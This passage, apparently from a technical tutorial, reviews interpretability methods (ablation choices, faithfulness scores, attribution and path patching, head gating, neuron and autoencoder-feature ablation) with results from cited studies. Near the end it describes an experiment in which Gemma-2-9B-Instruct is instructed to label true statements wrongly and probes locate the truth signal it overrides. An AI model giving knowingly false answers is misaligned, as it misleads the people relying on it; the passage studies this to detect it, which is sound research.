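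The circuit's score also depended on the order of averaging and dividing. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 0.5. Averaging first gives 1.75 out of 2.05, or 85%. Taking each prompt's percentage first gives 75% and 500%, which average to 288%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues took the percentages first, they got a much higher score, and a few individual prompts exceeded 10,000%.

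Miller and colleagues conclude that the ablation method is part of the definition of the task. They demonstrate this on a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. One of its connections carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Resampling leaves that information intact, so the connection seems unnecessary, but zero ablation removes the information and the output fails. Three automatic search methods had failed to recover the "true" circuit fully because their designers had defined it with zero ablation and searched for it with resampling. When the definition and the search used the same ablation method, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

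In the discussion of a blog post on the same work, *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, one reader said that a sufficiently clear question has a correct ablation. The reader gave the example of zero ablation for asking how to reproduce a behaviour from scratch, and described mean ablation as only an approximation to resampling that takes less compute. The reply was that a single resampled activation biases the model towards one wrong answer. For example, if a circuit for naming an athlete's sport has three sports to choose from, a model that has lost the information scores 33% under mean ablation but 0% under resampling, because the inserted activations favour another sport.

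The reader then clarified that the target was the average output over many resampled values, $\mathbb{E}_y f(x, y)$, whereas mean ablation computes $f(x, \mathbb{E}\,y)$, the output for one averaged value. The two are equal if *f* is linear in *y*, but in a transformer they can differ greatly. Another commenter pointed out that "mean ablation" is underspecified without a dataset, and the post's writers agreed. An average over "Mary and John" sentences keeps the information that a name should come next, but an average over web text largely removes it.

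### What each score can detect

Accuracy is the share of prompts on which the right token has the highest probability. The logit difference compares that token with one chosen wrong token, and since both logits pass through the same normalisation,

$$z_{\text{right}} - z_{\text{wrong}} = \log p_{\text{right}} - \log p_{\text{wrong}}$$

These scores can order the same damage differently. Here are two made-up prompts from the repeated-word task, before and after an ablation:

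| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the right word | 0.80 → 0.40 | 0.40 → 0.36 |
| Probability of the strongest rival | 0.05 → 0.30 | 0.35 → 0.38 |
| Accuracy | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 |
| Fall in log-probability | 0.69 nats | 0.11 nats |
| Fall in logit difference | 2.48 | 0.19 |

On prompt 1, the correct word loses half its probability but remains the top choice, so accuracy stays the same. On prompt 2, a much smaller change switches the model's answer from correct to incorrect.

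Prompt 1 illustrates a ceiling effect. When the model has a large margin, intervening on a component can weaken the answer considerably without lowering accuracy. A floor effect occurs once accuracy is zero, because a site that just breaks the behaviour then gets the same score as one that destroys it. Huang warns that accuracy loses information at both ends.

Probability also cannot fall below zero, and this caused it to miss a head in Zhang and Nanda's experiments. Head 10 in layer 11, again counting from 0, works against the correct name, so restoring it in a corrupted run should lower that name's probability. But the word swap had already reduced the probability to 0.03, so it could fall by at most 0.03. Restoring the head lowered it by 0.022, short of the 0.027 needed for detection. The logit difference detected the head easily. Probability could also detect it when the corruption used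 noise, which left the probability at 0.13 and so allowed a larger fall.

The choice of score can also change which tokens appear to matter most. When Zhang and Nanda used noise to trace factual recall, the total effect at the subject's last token was 1.74 times that at its middle tokens when measured by probability, but only 0.77 times when measured by logit difference. The claim that facts are recalled at the subject's last token therefore looks stronger when the effect is measured by probability.

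They recommend the logit difference for most localisation work because it cancels out whatever affects both answers equally. A head that raises the logits of all names equally makes "Mary" more likely without helping the model choose it over "John", and it leaves the logit difference unchanged. For the same reason, the logit difference can miss some general damage. If an ablation makes both names a thousand times less likely and the model writes nonsense instead, the logit difference stays the same, while the log-probability of "Mary" falls by 6.9 nats. However, log-probability has no lower bound, so a few prompts with extreme falls can dominate the average.

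For the repeated-word task, a reasonable choice is to replace each head's output with its average over other sequences of the same form. This removes the identity of the words but keeps the information that a list is repeating. Log-probability can be the main score, reported alongside the logit difference between the right word and another word from the list. Rerunning the leading heads with a second replacement value is a precaution that takes little compute. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), for example, uses zero ablation throughout and repeats its main experiments with mean ablation. If a head leads under only one replacement value, as head 3 in Gemma does, the claim about it needs to be narrower.

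## Narrowing a layer result to attention heads

With a replacement value and a score chosen, the researcher can start to look inside the layer. The search usually runs in this order:

1. Split the layer's update into its attention output and its MLP output, and ablate each one separately.
2. If attention matters, score every head by ablating or patching it alone.
3. Ablate the highest-scoring heads together, and compare the result with the effect of removing all the heads in the layer and of removing an equal number of other heads.
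4. Find the token positions at which these heads have their effect, and the later components that use what they write.

The number of layers to search depends on which operation produced the layer result. After an update ablation, the candidates are the heads in the ablated layer, while after a state ablation at layer 6, they are all the heads in layers 1 to 6.

The first step is less clean than it looks, because in GPT-2 removing the attention output *a* also changes the MLP's input, *x + a*. If $m(\cdot)$ is the MLP as a function of its input, the possible runs are:

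| Run | What the layer adds to *x* |
|---|---|
| Normal | $a + m(x + a)$ |
| Attention zeroed, MLP recomputed | $m(x)$ |
| Attention zeroed, MLP frozen at its normal output | $m(x + a)$ |
| MLP zeroed | $a$ |

If the behaviour fails when the MLP recomputes but persists when the researcher freezes the MLP, the attention output matters mainly because the MLP in the same layer uses it. A list of important heads would then omit the MLP's role. In Pythia and GPT-J, the attention and MLP blocks run in parallel and both take *x* as input, so the two attention runs are identical.

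### Removing a single head

The researcher has to remove a head before the output matrix mixes the heads' results. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, does this with a hook, a function that runs just before the projection module and sets one head's columns of the input to zero. For head 3 of GPT-2 small, counting from 0, these are columns 192 to 255. Zeroing the same columns of the module's output would delete 64 of the 768 coordinates of the whole attention update. All 12 heads contribute to those coordinates, and most of head 3's contribution lies in the other 704. This mistake would not trigger an error message and might well lower the score (the section on matched control sets gives measurements of it).

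Many newer models use grouped-query attention, in which several heads compute their own queries but share one set of keys and values. In the notation of *Where Do LLMs Retrieve Network Information?* (Kadir, Hossain and colleagues, 2026), each query head still has its own attention pattern, result and block of the output matrix, so removing a head's result works as before. But patching keys or values affects every head that shares them. In Llama-3.1-8B, 32 query heads share 8 sets of keys and values, so changing one set alters four heads. Kadir and colleagues also warn against computing a head's width by dividing the stream's width by the number of heads, because some models use a different width and the slice would then cut across two heads.

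### Estimating every patch at once

Screening every head takes at least one forward pass per head. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, ran more than 50,000 head ablations, each on 10,000 examples, but only on models of up to six layers. They estimate that the compute needed to ablate every head grows as $N^{1.33}$ for a model with *N* parameters, because the compute per pass is proportional to *N* and the number of heads grows as $N^{0.33}$.

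Attribution patching replaces all these runs with a linear estimate. If *a* is a site's activation in the run that the researcher wants to alter, and *a′* is the value to insert, the estimated change in the score is

$$\widehat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial a}$$

The gradient measures how fast the score changes when the activation moves slightly, and the formula assumes this rate holds all the way to *a′*. For zero ablation, *a′* is 0, so the estimated effect (baseline minus ablated) is the activation times its gradient.

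One backward pass gives the gradient at every site. The whole calculation takes two forward passes, one for each prompt, and one backward pass, which uses about as much compute as two forward passes. The total is roughly equivalent to four forward passes, regardless of the number of sites. Exhaustive patching takes 36 times as much compute for the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, about 9,000 times as much for its 36,864 neurons, and 30,000 times as much for the 1,200 heads of GPT-2 XL at each of 100 token positions.

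The estimate fails where the model is far from linear between *a* and *a′*. Attention weights are the obvious case, because they come from a function that flattens out at both ends. For example, if a head chooses between two tokens with a score of 8 in favour of the first, the weight on the first token is $1/(1+e^{-8})$, or 0.9997, and its gradient is only 0.0003. If patching changes the score to −8, the weight falls to almost zero. The linear estimate of that fall is 16 × 0.0003, or about 0.005, so a head that depended entirely on this choice would seem not to matter.

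Large changes cause similar errors. On the "Mary and John" sentences in GPT-2 small, the estimates are close to the true patching effects for single heads but poor for whole residual states and for the first MLP. Later layers use the first MLP's output almost as part of the embedding. Replacing either a whole residual state or this output also changes how layer normalisation rescales the rest of the stream.

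By construction, the estimates for the heads in a layer also sum exactly to the estimate for its attention output, so they cannot show that two heads are redundant. Attribution patching is therefore suited to making a shortlist, which the researcher then checks with real interventions. The shortlist should be generous, because missing a relevant head at this stage is worse than including an irrelevant one.

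### Four heads in a layer of sixteen

Xu's study includes the joint test and both of its comparisons. Its main model is small, with 51 million parameters and eight layers of 16 heads each. Xu trained it on simple stories with an extra task mixed in. Each passage for this task contains a secret code, which is one of 512 words, followed by other text and then a question about the code. The test set has 2,000 such passages.

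Xu chose the candidate heads without any ablation. At a series of checkpoints during training, Xu collected each head's result at the position of the answer and calculated how many directions these results spanned across the passages. If $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of the matrix of results, this number, the participation ratio, is

$$\text{PR} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big), \qquad p_i = \frac{\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j \sigma_j^2}$$

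A head that writes nearly the same thing for every passage has a ratio near 1. In four heads of layer 0, the first layer, the ratio rose from about 2 to more than 20 just as the model learned the task. The choice of heads did not use ablation scores, so chance ablation results could not have inflated the effect.

Xu then zeroed the heads at the checkpoint Xu labels fully trained, step 4,000. The loss column shows prediction error on ordinary text, so higher is worse.

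| Layer-0 heads removed | Accuracy on the code | Drop | Language-model loss | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.843 | | 1.706 | |
| 3 | 0.831 | 0.012 | 1.712 | 0.006 |
| 6 | 0.807 | 0.036 | 1.740 | 0.034 |
| 14 | 0.772 | 0.071 | 1.715 | 0.009 |
| 15 | 0.596 | 0.247 | 1.725 | 0.019 |
| 3, 6, 14 and 15 | 0.151 | 0.692 | 1.823 | 0.117 |
| 0, 1, 5 and 7 (control) | 0.847 | −0.004 | 1.802 | 0.096 |
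| All 16 | 0.129 | 0.714 | 3.963 | 2.257 |

Removing the whole layer's attention stops the retrieval, but it also makes the model much worse at predicting ordinary text, so that result alone is weak evidence about retrieval. Removing only the four candidate heads lowers accuracy by 0.692, which is 97% of the 0.714 drop from removing the whole layer's attention. It raises the loss on ordinary text by 0.117, about 5% of the 2.257 rise for the whole layer. Removing the control heads raises the loss nearly as much as removing the candidates but leaves accuracy unchanged, so removing an arbitrary four heads from this layer is not enough to stop the retrieval.

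The four single-head drops sum to 0.366, about half of the joint drop of 0.692, for reasons covered in the section on parts that do not add up. A researcher who screened heads one at a time and kept only those with large effects would have kept head 15 and probably discarded head 3, whose removal alone causes a drop of 1.2 percentage points.

Some of the 97% may be a floor effect. Removing the four heads lowers accuracy almost to 0.129, the level with all 16 removed, so the test could barely detect any contribution from the other 12. At step 800, when the baseline was 0.982, removing the four heads lowered accuracy to 0.396 and removing all 16 lowered it to 0.135, so the four accounted for only 69% of the layer's effect. (For step 4,000, the caption to one of Xu's charts gives a fall from about 0.96 to 0.20, which does not match the table but leads to the same conclusion.) Removing the control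 heads also had an effect on a harder version of the task, with longer gaps and distracting words, where it raised accuracy from 0.221 to 0.340.

The four heads' attention patterns fit the causal result. At the answer position, each puts between 14% and 27% of its attention on the place where the passage first states the code. No other head in the layer puts more than about 6% there.

Xu trained the same architecture from five other random starting points, and the method picked out different heads each time, all of them in later layers. In one of these models, removing the four candidate heads from layers 6 and 7 lowered accuracy from 0.526 to 0.273, while removing random heads from those layers left it at 0.518. But removing heads 3, 6, 14 and 15 of layer 0, the ones that had mattered in the first model, lowered it to 0.251. Xu concludes that both models use these heads. But head numbers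 don't correspond between models trained from different random starts, and Xu reports no control set from layer 0 of the second model, so removing any four heads of that layer might have lowered accuracy as much.

Removing a set of heads can have a weak effect because the researcher has not found all the relevant heads, even if the model does not spread the task widely. Xu's tests of induction, the continuation of a repeated pattern, in larger models show this. Pythia-410M predicted the right token in 3.7% of very hard random sequences. Removing the six heads with the highest spectral scores lowered this to 2.1%. Xu then screened all 384 heads by how strongly they attend to the token that induction requires. Removing the top eight lowered accuracy to 0.1%, and removing eleven lowered it to zero.

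The controls were less reliable here. In OLMoE, a model with seven billion parameters, removing four induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.8% to zero, but removing random heads from the same layers also lowered it, to 1.3%. In Pythia-1B, removing one random set of heads raised accuracy from 4.05% to 36.05%. Eight further random sets gave a mean of 8.02%, with values from 0.65% to 28.30%, and Xu could not find the cause. A single random set would therefore have been a poor estimate of the typical effect.

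### Learning which heads to keep

Screening heads one at a time misses those that matter only in combination, and a model with 144 heads has far too many combinations to test. Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Head Gating*, search over all the heads together. They multiply each head's result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, just before the output matrix. The model's own weights stay fixed, and gradient descent adjusts the gates to minimise

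$$\mathcal{L}(G) = -\sum_{(x,y)} \log P(y \mid x;\, G) \;-\; \lambda \sum_{l,h} \sigma^{-1}(G_{l,h})$$

The first term rewards gates that make the right answer *y* more likely. If a head makes no difference, this term does not move its gate, so a gate near 1 could mean either that the head is needed or that nothing has pushed the gate down. To distinguish these cases, the second term weakly pushes every gate towards 1 when λ is positive and towards 0 when λ is negative. Nam and colleagues first fit the gates with λ at zero, then continue from there once with λ positive and once with λ negative, which gives each head two values, $G^+$ and $G^-$.

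| Role | $G^+$ (pushed towards 1) | $G^-$ (pushed towards 0) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facilitating | High | High | $G^-$ |
| Interfering | Low | Low | $1 - G^+$ |
| Irrelevant | High | Low | $G^+ (1 - G^-)$ |

The method needs only examples with answers, not corrupted prompts, and it can handle answers many tokens long. Fitting takes minutes, even for models with billions of parameters. Nam and colleagues applied it to four Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. On grammar and common-sense questions, about a quarter of the heads had a facilitation score of at least 0.5, and over 60% were irrelevant. On mathematics problems, 53% of the heads were facilitating.

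These figures describe individual fits, and the heads identified vary between fits. For grammar in Llama-3.2-1B, 72.1% of heads were facilitating in at least one of ten fits with different random seeds, but only 1.2% were in all ten. For mathematics, the figures were 81.1% and 38.3%. Nam and colleagues infer that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, any of which is enough for the task. An "irrelevant" head is therefore one the model can do without while certain others remain. A single fit identifies a sufficient set, but showing that a particular head is necessary requires consistent results across many fits.

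A variant of the method separates two components of a task by fitting the gates to preserve performance on one version of the task and destroy it on the other. In one test, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct had to turn singular nouns into plurals, either from ten examples or from a written instruction. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates on five other tasks to destroy the use of instructions. These gates lowered accuracy on the plurals from 98% to 0% with an instruction, but only from 98% to 92% with examples. The separation was less clean in the other direction, as gates that removed the use of examples also lowered accuracy with an instruction from 98% to 21%.

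Closing a gate is a gradual form of zero ablation, so a head could count as facilitating only because later layers need its average output. The gates also don't show what a head computes. Nam and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the method alongside patching experiments that test a specific hypothesis.

### Which later components use a head's output

A head can affect the answer by writing to the final state directly, by changing what later heads copy, or by changing where later heads attend. In the repeated-word task, for example, one head could record at the first "stone" that the previous word was "apple". A second head, which Olsson and colleagues call an induction head, could then use that record at the final "apple" to attend to "stone" and copy it. The first head does not act at the final position, so ablating it only there would have no effect. Ablating each head at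 one position at a time would show where each one acts.

Olsson and colleagues separate the routes with two kinds of head ablation. In a full ablation, they set the head's result to zero and let everything downstream recompute. In a pattern-preserving ablation, they first run the model normally and save every attention pattern. They then run it again with the head's result set to zero and force all later heads to use the saved patterns. Later heads still attend to the same positions, but they copy from states that lack the ablated head's contribution.

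For the pair of heads above, the choice of ablation affects whether the first head seems necessary. Under full ablation, both heads seem necessary, because the induction head cannot find "stone" without the first head's record. Under pattern-preserving ablation, the induction head attends to "stone" anyway, so removing the first head should do little harm. Xu's results illustrate full ablation. In Pythia-1B, removing three induction heads lowered accuracy from 4.05% to 0.25%, and removing eight heads that attend to the previous token lowered it to zero, although the two sets share no heads.

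Olsson and colleagues used the pattern-preserving version for their main results because it is simple to interpret in models without MLPs. With the patterns fixed, every head is a linear operation, so ablating one is equivalent to subtracting every term that contains it from the logits, apart from the final rescaling. They measured in-context learning by how much better the model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In these models, almost all of it appeared to come from induction heads.

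In models with MLPs, the effects of ablating individual heads no longer add up. Olsson and colleagues note, for example, that ablating a head may shift the inputs to an MLP and break its neurons even if the head had no meaningful role, and that an MLP that normally uses two heads may work reasonably well with one. They therefore regard the ablations as only suggestive that induction heads account for most in-context learning in these models. Removing most of the other heads also increased their measure of in-context learning, apparently because the damaged model predicted some tokens badly until the context supplied them, which widened the gap between early and late tokens.

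Path patching is more selective. It changes a head's output for one chosen receiver and leaves it unchanged for all the others. Let head A normally add *u* to the stream, and let *u′* be what it adds on another prompt. If a later component B normally reads $x_B$, the researcher gives it

$$x_B + (u' - u)$$

while every component between A and B keeps its normal output. B recomputes from the altered input, and the layers after B run as usual. If B is the final conversion to logits, the change in the score is A's direct effect. The total effect is the change when everything after A recomputes, as in ordinary patching.

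| Test on head A | What changes downstream |
|---|---|
| Full ablation or ordinary patching | Everything that depends on A |
| Pattern-preserving ablation | What later heads copy, and the MLPs, but not where later heads attend |
| Path patching from A to B | B, and whatever depends on B |
| Path patching from A to the logits | The logits alone |

Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output in the "Mary and John" task. They first looked for heads with a large direct effect on the logits and found those that copy the name. They then patched paths into these heads' queries, which determine where the heads attend, and found four heads in layers 7 and 8 (counting from 0) that steer the name-copying heads away from the repeated name. These four affect the answer mainly through the name-copying heads, so a search for direct effects alone would have missed them. They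 let the MLPs recompute along each path, so their "direct" effects include routes through MLPs. Researchers differ on this convention and should state which one they used.

### From heads to single output dimensions

Kadir and colleagues followed most of this procedure in five recent open-weight models, three from Alibaba's Qwen family and two from Google's Gemma 4, and then tried to go below individual heads. Their prompts contain a website's name and its IP address, and the model has to copy one of them. They zeroed each head at every position and ranked the heads by how much the log-probability of the answer's first token fell. For the top 50, they patched each head's output at the final position between this prompt and one with the same record but a different question. They kept heads whose removal hurt copying more than it hurt three other tasks, and discarded those that also responded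 to mere mentions of network vocabulary. This left between one and nine heads in each model.

A greedy search, which adds one head at a time to a growing ablated set, found sets that did equal damage but shared only three to five of 20 heads with the first ranking. The heads identified depend on the search method, as do the gates of Nam and colleagues.

The causal evidence for the final sets of heads is uneven. When Kadir and colleagues inserted the heads' outputs into a prompt that asked something else, the log-probability of the address rose by 9.35 nats in Qwen3.5-4B but by only 0.18 in Gemma-4-E2B. Random sets of the same size did worse in every model. When they replaced the heads' outputs in the copying prompt, the log-probability fell by 0.103 nats in Qwen3.5-4B and by 0.000 in three of the other models. Kadir and colleagues explain that it was already close to zero, which left little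 room for a drop, but a log-probability near zero can still fall a long way. A large margin might hide some weakening, but these three models did not need the heads' normal output at the final position to begin the right answer.

The study then divides each head further. If $O_h$ is a head's result and $W_O^{h}$ its block of the output matrix, with rows and columns arranged so that the result comes first, its contribution is a sum over the result's dimensions:

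$$O_h W_O^{h} = \sum_{j} O_h[j]\; W_O^{h}[j,:]$$

Kadir and colleagues call each dimension *j* a neuron. These differ from MLP neurons because a standard attention block doesn't apply a nonlinear function to each one separately. They zeroed the dimensions one at a time, took the one with the largest effect, and tested how well a simple classifier could use it to detect when the model was retrieving network information. They measured this by AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random positive prompt higher than a random negative one, which is 0.5 at chance. The second test used the same classifier, without retraining, on internet records from an independent source, with trivia questions for comparison.

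| Model | All selected heads, original data | Best dimension, original data | All selected heads, new data | Best dimension, new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.535 |
| Qwen3-8B | 1.000 | 0.665 | 1.000 | 0.422 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.285 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.995 | 0.866 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 1.000 | 0.969 | 0.971 | 0.463 |

On the original data, one dimension seemed to be enough in most models. In Qwen3-8B it was no better than a randomly chosen dimension, although the single selected head worked perfectly when used whole. On the new data, accuracy with the single dimensions fell below chance in three models, while the heads kept nearly all their accuracy. Without any intervention, ranking the dimensions by how much information they carried about the prompt type picked the same one as ablation in only one of the five models.

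These classifier scores are correlational, so they are weaker evidence than the patching results. The heads scored perfectly, but both Gemma detectors flagged every prompt that asked for an IP address without supplying a record, which means they responded to the wording of the question.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that a single dimension of a head is a natural unit. For any rotation *R*,

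$$O_h W_O^{h} = (O_h R)(R^{\top} W_O^{h})$$

A standard attention block with rotated value and output weights would therefore compute the same thing, with the information spread differently over its dimensions. Rotating MLP neurons would change the result, because the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately.

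## Narrowing further to neurons and learned features

Heads account for only part of what a layer adds. If removing the MLP output also breaks the behaviour, the researcher can test individual neurons. The researcher can also use a sparse autoencoder to test features of the whole state. Both tests are easy to write down, since each subtracts a term from a sum. The results are harder to interpret than those for heads because it is less obvious what a neuron or a feature represents.

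### Removing one neuron

Replacing the activation of neuron *k* with a constant *c*, usually zero or the neuron's mean, changes the MLP output *m* to

$$m' = m - (s_k - c)\, v_k$$

where *s* is the neuron's activation and *v* its outgoing direction. As with heads, the researcher has to make the change before the output matrix mixes the contributions.

Under superposition, a neuron can respond to several unrelated features, and ablating it removes its contribution to all of them. If ablating a neuron that responds to both French text and dates makes the model worse at French, a researcher who tested only French might call it a French neuron. The ablation may also understate how much the model uses information about French, because the rest of that information is spread over other neurons.

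An independent researcher ranked the 239,616 MLP neurons of Gemma-2-2B by their effect as estimated by attribution patching. Patching the top 100 raised the target word's logit by 11.06, compared with 0.05 for random neurons. In another test, patching one neuron in layer 19 raised the logit of "Sacramento" by 5.7. A reader objected that a ranking by gradient would find a few neurons with large effects even if the neurons were random. The comparison with random neurons does not answer this objection, because those neurons were not selected for their effect. Testing the chosen neurons on new prompts would show whether they have a stable role.

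### Subtracting a feature

An autoencoder's encoder takes the state at a token and returns a strength for every feature. To ablate a chosen set *S*, the researcher encodes the state, multiplies each chosen feature's strength by its direction, subtracts the products, and lets the model run on:

$$x' = x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j f_j$$

The strengths differ from token to token, and where a feature is inactive the state doesn't change at all.

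Ablating a feature differs from removing its direction because features overlap. Suppose a feature has strength 5 and a second active feature has strength 10, with a cosine of 0.2 between their directions. Ignoring everything else in the state, the state's component along the first direction is 5 + 10 × 0.2 = 7. Ablating the first feature subtracts 5, while removing the direction subtracts all 7, including the 2 that comes from the second feature.

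### The reconstruction error

Some researchers instead overwrite the state with the autoencoder's reconstruction, leaving out the chosen features. Since $x = b + \sum_j a_j f_j + e$, the model then receives

$$b + \sum_{j \notin S} a_j f_j \;=\; x - \sum_{j \in S} a_j f_j - e$$

The two methods differ by the last term. Because substitution also removes the reconstruction error *e*, it changes the output even when *S* is empty. This error can contain information that the model uses but the autoencoder failed to capture.

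*ReSAE* (Poduval, Yeung and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much a model's predictions worsen when autoencoder reconstructions replace its states. Ordinary autoencoders on four layers of Pythia-1.4B recovered 82–90% of the variance in the states. The researchers also trained a second kind, which reconstructs only the part of a layer's state that a linear map cannot predict from an earlier layer. With these in all four layers, the model's loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398, so the probability of the right token fell by about 13% on a typical token. This was the best case, because every autoencoder received states from an undisturbed run. In a normal run, the later autoencoders receive states that the earlier substitutions have altered, and the errors build up.

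The second kind of autoencoder recovered less variance than the ordinary kind but raised the loss less in this test, so the size of the error is a poor guide to how much the model depends on what the autoencoder misses.

A researcher who has to substitute the reconstruction for the original state can use the run with the full reconstruction as the baseline, so that both runs lack *e*. The comparison then isolates the effect of the chosen features, but in a model that the substitution has already impaired. Subtracting the features from the original state avoids this impairment.

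### Circuits made of features

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) keep the error as part of the model. They attach autoencoders to the attention outputs, MLP outputs and residual stream of Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. Every feature and every error vector at each token position becomes a node in a graph. They then look for the nodes that matter for making a verb agree with its subject, as in "The girls that the teacher sees have".

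For each sentence, a partner sentence differs only in whether the subject is singular or plural. A node's effect is the change in the score when its value comes from the partner. Marks and colleagues estimate this for all nodes with gradients and keep those above a threshold. Plain attribution patching was accurate for most nodes but too low in the earliest layers, so they average the gradient over ten points between the two values:

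$$\widehat{\Delta} = (a' - a) \cdot \frac{1}{10} \sum_{k=0}^{9} \left. \frac{\partial\, \text{score}}{\partial a} \right|_{a' + \frac{k}{10}(a - a')}$$

Averaging over the ten points also corrects the estimate in the attention example from the previous section. The weight is now predicted to fall by 0.999, which is right, instead of the 0.005 predicted from the single gradient.

To test a circuit *C*, they set every node outside it to its mean and calculate

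$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

where *m* is the average score, *M* the full model and ∅ the model with every node at its mean. About 100 nodes explained most of the performance in Pythia and about 500 did in Gemma. With neurons in place of features, explaining half took around 1,500 and 50,000. These scores cover only the later two-thirds of each circuit, because early features respond to particular words and the test sentences used different ones.

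Node counts understate the size of feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues point out, because an error node counts as one node but is a whole vector, 512 numbers long in Pythia-70M. Removing the error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupted the model, and no circuit could reach the earlier scores. Removing only the attention and MLP errors did less damage. Some of the circuits' performance therefore depends on information that nobody has interpreted.

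The opposite test, ablating the circuit's nodes, is a fairer comparison for neurons. Ablating a few nodes of the feature circuit eliminated the behaviour, even with every error node left in place, while eliminating it by ablating neurons took hundreds of them in Pythia and thousands in Gemma.

Marks and colleagues use "neuron" to mean any single coordinate of an activation vector, not just a hidden unit of an MLP. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that circuits of MLP neurons can be as sparse and faithful as circuits of features if the attribution method is good enough. The section on choosing the granularity covers benchmark comparisons.

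The circuits a person can read through are also less complete. For subject-verb agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues chose thresholds that left 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma. Some features detected whether the subject was singular or plural, others marked the end of the clause, and others promoted the matching verb form. Both circuits had a faithfulness of 0.21, so they account for about a fifth of the behaviour.

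### Removing gender from a classifier

A second experiment in the same paper shows what happens when one unit serves two functions. Marks and colleagues trained classifiers to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses. They tested the classifiers on a balanced set with men and women in both professions. Ideally, the predictions would match the profession every time and the gender half the time.

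They found the features that the classifiers used, read the texts on which each was active, and zeroed the 55 in Pythia and 43 in Gemma that seemed irrelevant to the profession. For comparison, they used the labels of the balanced set to find the same number of features, or neurons, with the most influence on gender.

| Units ablated | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Gemma: profession | Gemma: gender |
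|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 87.4% | 67.7% | 81.9% |
| Random features | 61.8% | 87.5% | 67.3% | 82.3% |
| Features chosen by reading | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% | 51.5% |
| Features chosen with labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 80.8% | 53.7% |
| Neurons chosen with labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 65.1% | 84.3% |

Ablating features removed nearly all the dependence on gender. Ablating neurons removed some of it in Pythia and none in Gemma, even though the neurons were chosen using labels that the reading method did not have. Marks and colleagues explain that the neurons most involved in predicting gender also help predict the profession.

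That is probably part of the reason, but comparing equal numbers of neurons and features favours features here. If gender is spread over thousands of neurons, ablating 43 of them leaves most of it in place, whatever else those neurons do. The replacement values also differed, with neurons set to their means and features to zero. A fairer test would ablate more and more neurons until the dependence on gender disappeared, then measure how well the profession could still be predicted.

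### Features that a probe reads

Researchers often find candidate features with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tested whether the model uses the features that a probe reads. They instructed Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to answer wrongly when labeling factual statements "True" or "False". Their probe, a direction *w* in the residual stream at layer 20, separated true statements from false ones almost perfectly.

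They ranked the 16,384 features of an autoencoder at that layer in two ways:

$$\text{probe score}_j = |w \cdot f_j|, \qquad \text{gradient score}_j = \mathbb{E}\left| \frac{\partial\,(z_{\text{True}} - z_{\text{False}})}{\partial a_j} \right|$$

The first measures how closely a feature's direction aligns with the probe, and the second measures how sensitive the answer is to the feature's strength. The two lists shared two of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200. These overlaps far exceed the 0.02 and 2.4 features expected by chance, but they are still a small share of the top features.

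Tiwari and colleagues then subtracted sets of 16 features from the state and counted how many answers changed.

| How they chose the 16 features | Answers flipped | Relative shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.399 |
| High on both rankings | 12.1% | 0.049 |
| Alignment with the probe | 6.1% | 0.164 |
| Gradient | 5.4% | 0.055 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.002 |

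The features best aligned with the probe moved its reading three times as much as the features high on both rankings, but flipped half as many answers. Differences in the size of the intervention do not explain this. The aligned features made up 13.9% of the state's norm and the features high on both rankings only 5.7%. (The section on matched control sets returns to controls of equal norm.)

The gradient ranking on its own did no better than the probe ranking. Tiwari and colleagues give several possible reasons, one of which follows from the formula. Neither ranking includes the feature's strength, so both can rank highly features that are nearly always inactive, and subtracting an inactive feature has no effect. Attribution patching, which multiplies the gradient by the strength, would have been a stronger comparison.

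The first row of the table supports the same conclusion. Tiwari and colleagues chose those 16 features by training a mask to reproduce the probe's reading from as few features as possible, which takes both alignment and strength into account. Only three of the 16 were among the 16 best aligned. The full set flipped nearly as many answers as removing the whole probe direction, which flipped 18.1%. In this case, the features that contributed most to the probe's reading drove behaviour, and judging features by the probe's weights alone was misleading. Tiwari and colleagues draw the same distinction, although their paper's title suggests a broader conclusion.

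Features high on both rankings had a smaller advantage when the researchers ranked features on half of the statements and tested them on the other half. In that test, 28 such features flipped 12.2% of answers, compared with 8.5% for features that only the probe ranked highly and 1.0% for random ones.

It is less clear what these features represent. On 800 statements, ablating 16 of the features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four the other way. The model had originally answered "True" to 710 of the statements, so there were few answers to flip from "False" to "True". Tiwari and colleagues take the consistent direction as a sign that the features carry the truth signal, but features that merely favour the word "True" would produce much the same pattern. The study's coherence check would not distinguish these explanations, because it counts any "True" or "False" answer as valid.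 Repeating the test with other labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", would help to separate them. Tiwari and colleagues claim only that the features, in one layer of one model, influence this answer, and don't say that they implement deception.

### Specific features in models of cells

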